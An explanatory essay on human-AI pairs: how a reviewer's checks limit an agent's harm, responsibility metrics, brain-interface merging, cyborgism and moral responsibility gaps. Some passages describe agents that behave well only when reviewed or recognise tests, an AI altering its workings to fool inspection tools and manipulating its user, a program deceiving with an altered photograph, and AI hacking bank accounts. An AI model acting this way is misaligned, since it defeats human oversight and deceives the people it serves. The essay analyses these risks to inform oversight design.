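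An improvement to the agent can therefore make the pair more dangerous. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, so 0.2 per cent get through. An update then halves the harmful actions to 1 per cent by removing the conspicuous ones, and the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of those that are left. Now 0.7 per cent get through. An assessor who tested the new agent alone and assumed the old catch rate would have predicted 0.1 per cent.

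Sometimes the event that makes a safeguard necessary also disables it. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, it also caused the unit that powered the system to shut down. Similarly, a forged invoice that deceives the program can also defeat the owner's check if the owner sees only the program's summary.

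Now suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, about 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer checks 60 at random, one a minute, before they take effect. On average, she will see 1.2 harmful actions an hour. At this speed, her skill makes little difference to how many get through, which is 18.9 an hour if she catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions she sees and 19.6 if she catches 30 per cent.

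In general, the share of actions that do harm is

p × (1 − r × d),

where p is the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, r is the share of those that the reviewer sees in time, and d is the share she catches of those she sees. She could raise r to 1 by checking all 1,000 actions, but she would have 3.6 seconds for each, and d would almost certainly fall. A filter that sent her the riskiest actions would help more. If her 60 included 16 of the 20 harmful ones and she caught 90 per cent of these, only 5.6 an hour would get through. The assessor would then have to test the filter too.

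Bainbridge saw this problem in industrial control. When a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if an operator has to monitor the details, the computer must work at a pace and by methods the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought that a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

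*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion essay on military AI, describes how human judgement moves away from the moment of action as autonomy grows. Officers first make decisions with the machine's advice, then supervise what it does, and finally influence it only through design and policy. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. This is too optimistic for a fast agent, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer can check only 60 of the 1,000 actions. Their proposal for mandatory human checks above certain thresholds could still help if the thresholds pick out the dangerous actions.

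### What a record of the pair leaves out

Two pairs can have the same safety record for different reasons. In one, 2 per cent of the agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them. In the other, 0.2 per cent are harmful and the reviewer catches none. Harmful actions that get through make up 0.2 per cent of the agent's actions in both pairs. If both agents ran without review, that rate would rise to 2 per cent in the first pair and stay the same in the second. An assessor has to see what each agent does alone to tell the pairs apart.

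This matters even more if the agent and the reviewer have different goals. An agent that proposes only acceptable actions because the reviewer would refuse the others has the same record as one that would behave well anyway. Studying only the pair gives the assessor no chance to tell these agents apart. Testing the agent alone is an imperfect remedy, since it may behave differently if it can recognise the test.

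People also change their software, and makers sell the same software to many people. Ten programs and 10,000 owners are only 10,010 members, but they could form 100,000 pairs, too many for anyone to test. An assessor could test every member and combine the scores, but this works only if owners catch about the same share of mistakes from every program, which the calculation above gives us reason to doubt. A workable compromise is to test each program alone and with a sample of the people who will use it. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its environment, so an assessor should repeat these tests after a major update.

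Treating the pair as a unit is most defensible when the same person and machine always work together at a pace the person can follow and on tasks that rarely change. Otherwise, an assessor needs most of the following measurements.

| What to measure | Whom to test | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, sorted by severity | Agent alone | The danger when nobody is checking |
| Share of the agent's own harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and of its harmless ones that she refuses | Both, including late in a shift and after months of use | Whether her checks work on this agent's mistakes |
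| Share of harmful actions she sees before they take effect | Both | How much her skill can matter |
| Time needed to stop the agent, compared with the time before damage becomes permanent | Both, through the real interface | Whether a refusal arrives soon enough |
| How well she does the task without the agent | Person alone | Whether she can take over |

These measurements require a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.2 per cent of a pair's actions do harm, an assessor needs to see about 1,500 independent actions, none of them harmful. The catch rate is harder to measure. If 20 of a thousand actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 18, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Planting harmful actions would give the assessor more cases, but Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators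 would stop trusting it. A reviewer who expects planted errors may also check more carefully than usual.

### Merging with AI

Some people hope that joining a human to an AI system will itself serve as a safety measure. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, reports that Elon Musk has said Neuralink's purpose is to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The name of Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that OpenAI's head Sam Altman co-founded, suggests a similar ambition.

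The argument for merging starts from the narrow interface. If a person can send only about ten bits a second, a fast AI system has to do most things without her. With a faster link, she could follow more of its reasoning, correct it sooner, and put more of her own wishes into what it does. The most thorough case niplav found is a 2017 essay by Tim Urban, which compares an AI system joined to the brain with the brain's own layers. The cortex already works with the limbic system, an older group of structures involved in emotion. But niplav replies that the limbic system is not much like a planner that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals, which an unaligned AI system could be.

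niplav tries to separate several things "merging" could mean. A person's reactions to possible outcomes might serve as the AI system's reward. She might watch its reasoning and stop it when it went wrong. She might take over one of its functions, such as long-term planning, or be able to override its choices. Each of these gives her some control, but a system with aims of its own would have a reason to remove that control, because her interference would keep it from achieving those aims. On this view, merging is safe only if the AI system is already aligned or is not the kind that pursues a goal as far as it can.

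Another of niplav's objections is that most of these proposals amount to faster interaction. Suppose a brain implant lets the reviewer check 120 actions an hour instead of 60. The unchecked share falls from 94 to 88 per cent. If the agent then becomes twice as fast, the share returns to 94 per cent. A better interface can help a person only so much, while AI systems may keep getting faster.

In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Carl Shulman (2023) argues that the bottleneck is human thinking speed rather than the interface, which fits the measurements of people who memorise cards or study a Rubik's cube. He also argues that an advanced AI system that is trying to help will understand what people want from ordinary speech, and that nobody should give a system they don't trust the power to read from and write to their brain. A faster link would therefore add little if the system is trying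 to help, and would be dangerous if it can't be trusted. This leaves out systems that try to help but misunderstand what people want. Quicker corrections could be useful there, but only as fast as the person can think of them.

Shulman sees some possible uses for brain interfaces, such as letting the leaders of the United States and China verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. But he expects that human enhancement would let people keep up with such AI for no more than a few weeks or months. As the machine improved and the brain stayed much the same, a merged system would in effect become an AI system, and its safety would depend almost entirely on the machine.

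A wider channel also lets the machine influence the person more. According to niplav, people have evolved some defences against manipulation through speech, but probably none against manipulation of their nerve cells. An implant that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, but the AI system could still learn a great deal about its user's psychology and might influence her through an ordinary screen. If it knew which tools she used to inspect it, it could alter its own workings to make the tools' results misleading.

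Such influence would be hard to detect from the pair's behaviour. If the machine gradually changed what its user wanted, she would refuse fewer of its proposals, and one set of goals would describe the two of them better than before. The pair would look more like one agent in the single-model sense, even though she had lost control of it.

### Cyborgism

In 2023, several AI safety researchers proposed a different way to combine people and AI, which they called cyborgism. They wanted to speed up safety research without building autonomous agents. They suggested using a language model that only predicts how a text might continue and hasn't been trained further to act as an assistant. Such a model can imitate many characters and lines of thought but, in their view, has no stable goals of its own, so the human supplies them.

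The main tool, called Loom, shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user picks one, discards others, or returns to an earlier point. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies three bits of information. A 100-word continuation contains about 500 bits, by the earlier estimate of one bit per character, so the model supplies nearly all of the information. One early user could still steer a text anywhere without writing a word, though the interface limited how much they could control at once.

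If the model has no goals, it is more like Otto's notebook than a colleague, and the pair's goals are the user's. This is a more definite proposal than merging, and it works with a narrow interface. But the evidence that it speeds up research is mostly anecdotal, as its proponents acknowledge. They also worry that usefulness and agency tend to grow together. Just as a missile is more accurate if it can steer itself, a language model is more useful if it can finish a task alone. The user's choices could even be used to train a system that makes such choices without her. There would be a strong incentive to build one, because if the model did 90 per cent of the work, the user's 10 per cent would limit the speedup to a factor of ten.

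Critics question whether the human does all the steering. The model determines which eight continuations she sees, and if all eight rest on the same mistaken assumption, she can't correct it by choosing among them. Some critics also fear that the combination could develop a goal that neither member had at the start.

The safety of cyborgism therefore depends on the model by itself not pushing texts towards ends of its own. Good results from the pair can't establish this, because a skilled user may be constantly correcting the model. An assessor could replace the user's choices with random ones and read many of the resulting texts. If texts with very different starting points kept arriving at the same conclusion, the model would be doing some of the steering.

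## How much of an outcome can be attributed to the human?

A person who steers a language model by choosing among eight continuations supplies less than 1 per cent of the information in the text, but all of the text depended on her if she could have stopped it at any sentence. Both claims are about her causal responsibility, not blame. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed several measures of causal responsibility, and the same person can score zero on one and the maximum on another.

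### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, follow information through the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished. At each of the first three stages, the machine and the person each have their own variables.

| Stage | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Y₁ … Yₘ, its readings of m features of the situation | X₁ … Xₘ, her readings of them |
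| Analysing it | Yₐ, the probability it gives to each possible state of the world | Xₐ, the probabilities she gives |
| Choosing an action | Yₛ, the action its algorithm selects | Xₛ, the action she selects |
| Acting | Z, the action that the two of them carry out | Z |

Some features may be visible to only one side. The invoice program has read the supplier's whole history, for example, while its owner remembers a phone call. Either side may also pass its results to the other. The person's share of the responsibility is then

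Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine computed. The denominator is the uncertainty for someone who knows none of it. The share is 0 if the machine's variables settle what happens, and 1 if they reveal nothing about it.

Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the system, so any variation in the outcome that the machine's variables don't explain must come from the person. They also assume that the person and the machine behave in a stable way over time, because the formula needs long-run probabilities.

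A narrow interface limits the person's share of the outcome. If the machine receives at most k bits from her before it acts, someone who knows all its computations has at most k bits of uncertainty about the action. Her share is therefore at most k/H(Z), where H(Z) is the entropy of the action in bits. When the owner chose "query it with the supplier" and the program wrote an email of about 750 bits, her choice supplied three bits, so her share was at most 3/750, or 0.4 per cent, if we count the program's random choices among its computations.

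### A weapon that needs approval

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as something that only resembles one. An operator sees the classification, has independent evidence, and decides whether to attack. In their main example, one object in five is a target.

They measure each side's accuracy by its sensitivity, d′, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 classifies 69 per cent of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classifies 87 per cent. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

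| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

Although the operator decides every attack, her causal responsibility for the outcome is nearly zero when the machine is much better than she is, because a rational operator then follows its recommendations. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Someone may have role responsibility for attacks but little causal responsibility for them.

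The operator's share of an outcome is larger when she and the machine disagree about values. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10 per cent when the two use similar thresholds. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, because she can no longer trust its recommendations to serve her aims. The human's share therefore tends to be lower in pairs that are easier to describe with one set of goals.

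The model attributes the same share of the outcome to the operator whether the weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she objects, because the same information leads to the same decision in both arrangements. This holds only because the model leaves out time. If she needs ten seconds to object to an attack that takes five, she has no influence on it, but she has a great deal if the weapon must wait for her approval. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and propose adding decision times and the limits of human channel capacity in later work.

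### Judgement, noise and agreement

In a simpler case, a machine recommends acting half the time and the user makes the final decision. The machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and errs equally often in both directions. If the user also acts half the time, the entropy of her decision, H(Z), is one bit, so her share equals the uncertainty about her decision that remains once we know the recommendation.

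| What the user does | Her share | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 10% |
| Reverses 10% of them at random | 0.47 | 82% |
| Reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ignores the machine and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 0.68 | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 50% |

The measure does not separate judgement from noise. A user who catches every mistake scores the same as one who presses the wrong button by accident one time in ten, and a user who answers by flipping a coin scores higher than either. The measure also attributes the interface's errors to the human, because the model assumes the interface makes none. If the owner tries to follow every recommendation but the button reverses one answer in ten, she still scores 0.47.

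We could separate the two users by also measuring how much each user's answer reveals about the right action to someone who already knows the recommendation. This is zero bits for the user who reverses recommendations at random and 0.47 bits for the user who catches every mistake. But calculating it requires a record of which actions were right, which the original measure does not need.

The ratio also underestimates the share of a user who ignores the machine. She would have made the same decisions without it, but she scores below 1 because the ratio attributes everything predictable from the machine's output to the machine. Her decisions are partly predictable from that output because she and the machine are both usually right. If both were always right, her share would be 0.

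Under this measure, a veto that was never needed also adds nothing to the human's share. An owner who examines a thousand recommendations and finds nothing wrong scores 0, the same as one who approves a thousand without reading them. If the first owner reverses one of the thousand, her share is about 0.01, even if that reversal saves the firm €50,000.

The share also depends on how an analyst describes the outcome, so the same person can appear to have full control or hardly any. Suppose the invoice program proposes each of its eight tasks equally often, and its owner refuses two proposals in a hundred, with nothing in the program's computations predicting which. If the outcome is whether a proposal goes ahead, the program's variables don't help predict it, so her share is 100 per cent. If the outcome is which task gets done, if any, the total uncertainty is 3.08 bits and her refusals account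 for 0.14 of them, so her share is under 5 per cent.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

People don't use machines as rationally as the weapon example assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square on the screen showed an automatic system's classification of the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

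The experimenters gave half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Every student worked with both a weak system, with a sensitivity of 1, and a strong one, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Theoretical responsibility is the share that a perfectly rational inspector would have. Measured responsibility is the share calculated by applying the formula to what students did. Felt responsibility is the students' average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to questions about how much they had relied on the system.

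| Student | System | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Behaviour differed most from theory when weak students used a strong system. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. With the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Their measured share was nearly four times the rational one, and the extra share made the results worse. This is good experimental evidence that a larger human share doesn't imply better human control.

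In a second experiment, with 30 weak students, the measured human share for the strong system was nearly the same, at 43 per cent. The students also used an equally sensitive system that its designers had tuned to miss almost no defects, but it also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The model predicted that the students would rely on this system much less, with a human share of 73 per cent. The measured share was 85 per cent.

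Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between theoretical and measured responsibility was 0.98. The two rose and fell together, which is useful for comparing designs, but they differed by over 30 percentage points in two conditions. The task was also far simpler than most real ones, and most participants were engineering students.

How responsible students felt closely tracked their measured responsibility. However, a statistical analysis suggested that they judged their contribution mainly by how good the system seemed, and less by what they had contributed. Asking operators how responsible they felt may therefore reveal more about their opinion of the machine than about their influence on the result.

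### Judging a single decision

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive resigned. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* to ask whether people should always be held responsible for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

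For repeated past decisions, they calculate the same entropy ratio from the record. The ratio requires long-run probabilities, which a single decision doesn't have, so they add two other measures. One measures the person's share in forming the information behind the decision by comparing three estimates of the situation, based on the machine's information alone, the person's own information alone, and both combined.

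share = D(combined, machine's) / [D(combined, machine's) + D(combined, person's)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The closer the combined estimate is to the estimate based on the machine's information alone, the smaller the person's share.

The other measure is how reasonable her action was given all the information she had. It equals e^(V − V*), where V is the expected value of her action and V* is that of the best available action, so the best action scores 1 and much worse ones score close to 0.

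Douer and Meyer give an abstract example that could describe a bank clerk who receives a fraud alert. One in five of the transactions she sees is fraudulent, and the alert raises the probability of fraud to 72 per cent. Her own evidence, perhaps from a long conversation with the customer, would by itself put the probability at 1 per cent. Together they give 8 per cent, which is much closer to her estimate than to the system's, so her share in the information is 79 per cent.

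Now suppose a correct decision is worth 10, blocking an honest payment costs 10, and letting a fraud through costs 20. The expected values are

- letting it through: 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6
- blocking it: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4

She lets it through, and it turns out to be a fraud. Her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness, because fraud was unlikely on the evidence. Most of the information behind the mistake came from her, even though she did nothing wrong.

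Reasonableness scores between 0 and 1 depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing all the payoffs by ten leaves the best action unchanged but raises the score for blocking the payment from practically zero to 0.2. An investigator also has to reconstruct what the clerk knew, which is hard if part of her evidence was a customer's tone of voice.

### What would have had to be different?

Computer scientists had already proposed another measure, which starts from a single event and asks what would have changed it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, which appeared in 2004, define the degree of responsibility as

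1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's action. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

With the machine that recommends acting half the time, the user's answer alone determines what happens. Her degree of responsibility is therefore 1 for every decision, whether she follows the machine, corrects it or flips a coin. The machine's recommendation also has a degree of 1 if she follows it, because a different recommendation would have led her to a different answer. If she ignores the machine, its recommendation has a degree of 0. The degrees needn't add up to 1, since an outcome can depend fully on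 two things at once.

A user who follows every recommendation thus scores 0 on the entropy ratio and 1 on this measure. The two scores are compatible because someone who knows the recommendations can predict everything she does, but each of her decisions would have gone the other way if she had answered differently.

Unlike the entropy ratio, the degree of responsibility counts an unused veto. If a program pays unless the owner objects, her silence has a degree of 1 for each payment, even if she is asleep. If the interface is too slow for her objection to stop a payment, her degree is 0. Her degree also depends on other safeguards. Suppose the firm adds two automatic checkers and pays if either checker approves or the owner doesn't object. If both checkers approve and she stays silent, both checkers would have to change their decisions before the payment depended on her, so her degree falls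 to 1/3 even though her behavior is the same.

Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and covers one known past event, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future events. They add that people and machines usually perform interdependent functions, whereas voters can replace each other. These objections are a good reason not to use the measure to choose between designs, but they matter less to someone investigating how one payment went wrong.

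Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what someone knew. It is her expected degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

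The owner who approved the refund request did not know that the program would support it with an altered photograph. Her degree of responsibility for the deception is 1, because the program would not have sent the photograph if she had refused. Her degree of blame is 0, because she assigned no probability to the deception. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care about what someone should have known. If a careful owner would have seen a 30 per cent chance of such a trick, her degree of blame by that standard is 0.3. What she should have known depends partly on what she could have learned through the interface.

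Even this measure covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives available. They say President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

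Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, revises the underlying definition of a cause to account for what is normal or typical, because normality is known to affect which causes people name. If a program has paid honest suppliers for years and one day pays a fraudster, most people would look for what was unusual that day rather than name the electricity supply, though the payment depended on that too.

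### Decisions that follow one another

An approval is usually one step in a longer sequence. Suppose the program pays a supplier late, the supplier charges a €100 fee, and the annoyed owner cancels the contract, which costs another €400. If the program had paid on time, the firm would have avoided the €500 loss, but €400 of it came through the owner's reaction.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, gives a systematic way to make such divisions. The method starts with the total counterfactual effect of an action, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. It separates the part of this effect that passes through other agents' later actions from the part that passes through changes in their environment. It then divides the first part among the individual agents according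 to a set of axioms. In the example, if we count the supplier as part of the environment, €400 passes through the owner and €100 through the supplier.

This is more informative than a single share, because it shows where someone could have interrupted the sequence. But the size of each part sometimes depends on the order in which we add them. Suppose the supplier waives the fee for customers who cancel, so that the late payment costs €400 in all. If we add the late payment first, the fee accounts for €100 and the owner's reaction for the other €300. If we add the cancellation first, the owner's reaction accounts for the whole €400. Any method of dividing the cost needs a rule for such cases, and the amount attributed to the owner depends on that rule.

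The method also requires a model of what the owner would have done if the program had acted differently. Engineers can't find this out by rerunning the owner's decision under different conditions, as they sometimes can with a program's.

### How lay people assign causation and blame

Courts often decide what caused a harm by relying on the common sense of people who have never seen these formulas. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The AI system averaged 80 for causation and 78 for blame, while the user averaged 42 and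 45.

A second experiment varied which of them chose the goal and which chose the method.

| Who chose what | Causation: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 |

The user's intention probably explains more of this pattern than the AI system's autonomy does, although Carro and Lagnado suggest that the results reflect autonomy. The first two rows differ in the user's intention as well as the system's autonomy, since the user is a criminal in the first and an innocent customer in the second. Between the second row and the third, the user stays innocent while the system becomes much more autonomous, and the ratings hardly change. Carro and Lagnado also observe that the higher rating always went to the party that chose the harmful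 act knowingly and without outside constraint.

Lay judgements of causation also seem to include some blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants put the chance of the losses at 24 in 100 without the user and 22 in 100 without the AI system, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Measures based only on what would have happened without each of them would give the two similar scores.

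Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the order and a person did the hacking. Participants again rated the human as the greater cause, at about 84 compared with 56 for the AI system. When the AI system had asked only for money and the person had thought of the hacking, the gap grew, with ratings of about 93 for the person and 27 for the AI system. So participants tended to hold a human more responsible than an AI system for doing the same thing.

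The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the ratings for the innocent user but hardly changed those for the AI system. Another version described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causation rating fell from 51 to 25 and her blame rating from 50 to 28, although she had done nothing different. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could have rated everyone highly, but they behaved as if there were a limited amount of responsibility to share.

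All five experiments used stories about the same crime, and results from other settings vary. According to Carro and Lagnado, earlier studies found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, but blamed a farming robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. Participants rated each party separately and had no way to rate the pair as a whole, so the experiments don't show whether people would ever hold a human and an AI system responsible as one agent.

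### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

These measures can settle some factual questions. A designer can use the entropy ratio to compare approval screens before anyone uses them. If the share is near zero, the approvals may change very little. An investigator can use the counterfactual test to find out whether a different answer from the owner would have prevented a particular loss. If it would not have, perhaps because the interface was too slow, it makes little sense to blame her for that answer, though she may still be to blame for relying on such an interface.

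None of these metrics measures how carefully the human acted. Suppose two owners have each approved every proposal for a year. One reads them all and has never found a mistake, while the other stopped reading in January. A forged invoice then arrives that would have fooled anybody, and both approve it. Each owner has an entropy ratio of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss, although only the one who stopped reading was careless.

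If blame followed the entropy ratio, people could also escape it by paying less attention. An owner who approved everything without reading it would reduce her share to zero by neglecting her job. A manufacturer could also reduce its customers' share to zero by giving them a button too crude to correct anything, and no one could tell from the ratio whether the owner or the manufacturer was at fault.

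Douer and Meyer worry about the opposite injustice, in which an operator who contributed little becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a system's faults. That worry is justified for operators whom the system left no real chance to intervene, but an operator who had that chance and ignored it can have an equally low share of the outcome. Telling them apart requires knowing what each could have seen and done in the time available, and what her job required.

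## Who is morally responsible when the pair causes harm?

Philosophers usually hold that someone deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues summarise the common view in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* as requiring that she caused the outcome, knew what it would involve, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. The owner who approved a refund request without knowing that her program would support it with an altered photograph does not clearly meet these conditions.

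### How an interface weakens control and knowledge

The owner's knowledge depends on what the interface shows her. The refund proposal left out the photograph, so she could not object to it. Her control depends on what she can send back. If the screen had mentioned the photograph, she could have refused the whole request, but the yes-or-no button gave her no way to ask for an honest request instead. If the button is also unreliable, her refusal may arrive as an approval, and she won't find out unless the program confirms which answer it received.

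Latency can remove control altogether. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes each way, so even at one centimetre a second, the vehicle travels 24 metres between the moment its camera picks up a hole and the moment her command to stop arrives. If the vehicle falls in, Matthias says, we would not hold her responsible.

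These limits excuse only someone who had no reason to expect them. An owner who knows that her button reverses one answer in ten, and still uses it to approve payments of €50,000, has chosen that risk. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) makes a similar point about a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. The user who switches it on already knows that she can't predict what it will do.

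### The responsibility gap

According to Matthias, the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that this transfer fails when machines learn while in use. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic by trial and error and leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and some errors are unavoidable when a system learns this way.

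Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it well enough.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee or control what it will do, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned.
3. The user often can't either, because the machine has information she lacks or works too fast for her to follow.
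4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, which can't suffer from punishment.
5. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.

The refund case supports much of this. If nothing on the screen would have made a careful owner suspicious, it is hard to blame her for the deception. Punishing the program would be pointless, though engineers should correct it. But the claim about makers is too strong. Although the maker could not have predicted that the program would alter this photograph on this day, it could have foreseen that a program trained to obtain refunds might deceive people to get them. It could also have made the screen list every attachment. People are often to blame for harms whose details they couldn't predict, as a restaurant that leaves fish in the sun is to blame when a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't have known which one would.

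A responsibility gap remains if the maker tested carefully for deception, found none, and told the owner honestly about the remaining risk. This will sometimes happen, so the problem is real, but it is smaller than the argument's conclusion implies.

Such cases could be seen as accidents. When nobody is at fault, as with the Mars vehicle, Matthias says that society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose this for automated cars. They argue that all users should pay through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all impose the same risk on others and only luck determines whose car hits someone. This would compensate the victims, but John Danaher points out that people harmed by what looks like a decision also want someone to punish. He calls the lack of a suitable target a retribution gap.

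### The human as supervisor

Nyholm thinks there are far fewer gaps than these arguments suggest, because the machines don't act independently. A simple robot that finds objects and puts them in a bucket is already an agent in a basic sense, since it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. The invoice program also follows rules and works under someone who can stop it. But Nyholm reserves "responsible agency" for those who can understand criticism of their actions and respond by defending or changing what they do. A current language model can write a fluent defence of its actions, though philosophers disagree about whether it understands the criticism. On Nyholm's view, the program is a subordinate in a collaboration, and responsibility lies with the people who start, supervise and manage it.

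It may be unclear which people are responsible. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, on autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars, which suggests each had a kind of control the person in the car lacked.

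Some philosophers object that such a machine can't collaborate, so its user is merely using an instrument. This would change the owner's responsibility little, because people are also responsible for how they use instruments. A more serious objection is that someone may be a supervisor only in name. The reviewer who could check 60 of an agent's 1,000 actions an hour is nominally in charge of all of them, but she can influence the other 940 only by switching the agent off.

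### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming a supervisor with similarly limited control over an AI system for all the harm the pair causes would put her in the same position.

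Elish's main examples are accidents in which the interface misled the operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system had information about the water level, but no instrument in the control room showed it directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the water level was too high and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

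In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. Neither pilot's control stick showed what the other pilot was doing, so neither knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning also stopped when the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace it.

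Elish objects that the public blamed the operators for failures that designers, managers and regulators had helped to cause. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and she writes that the Air France pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

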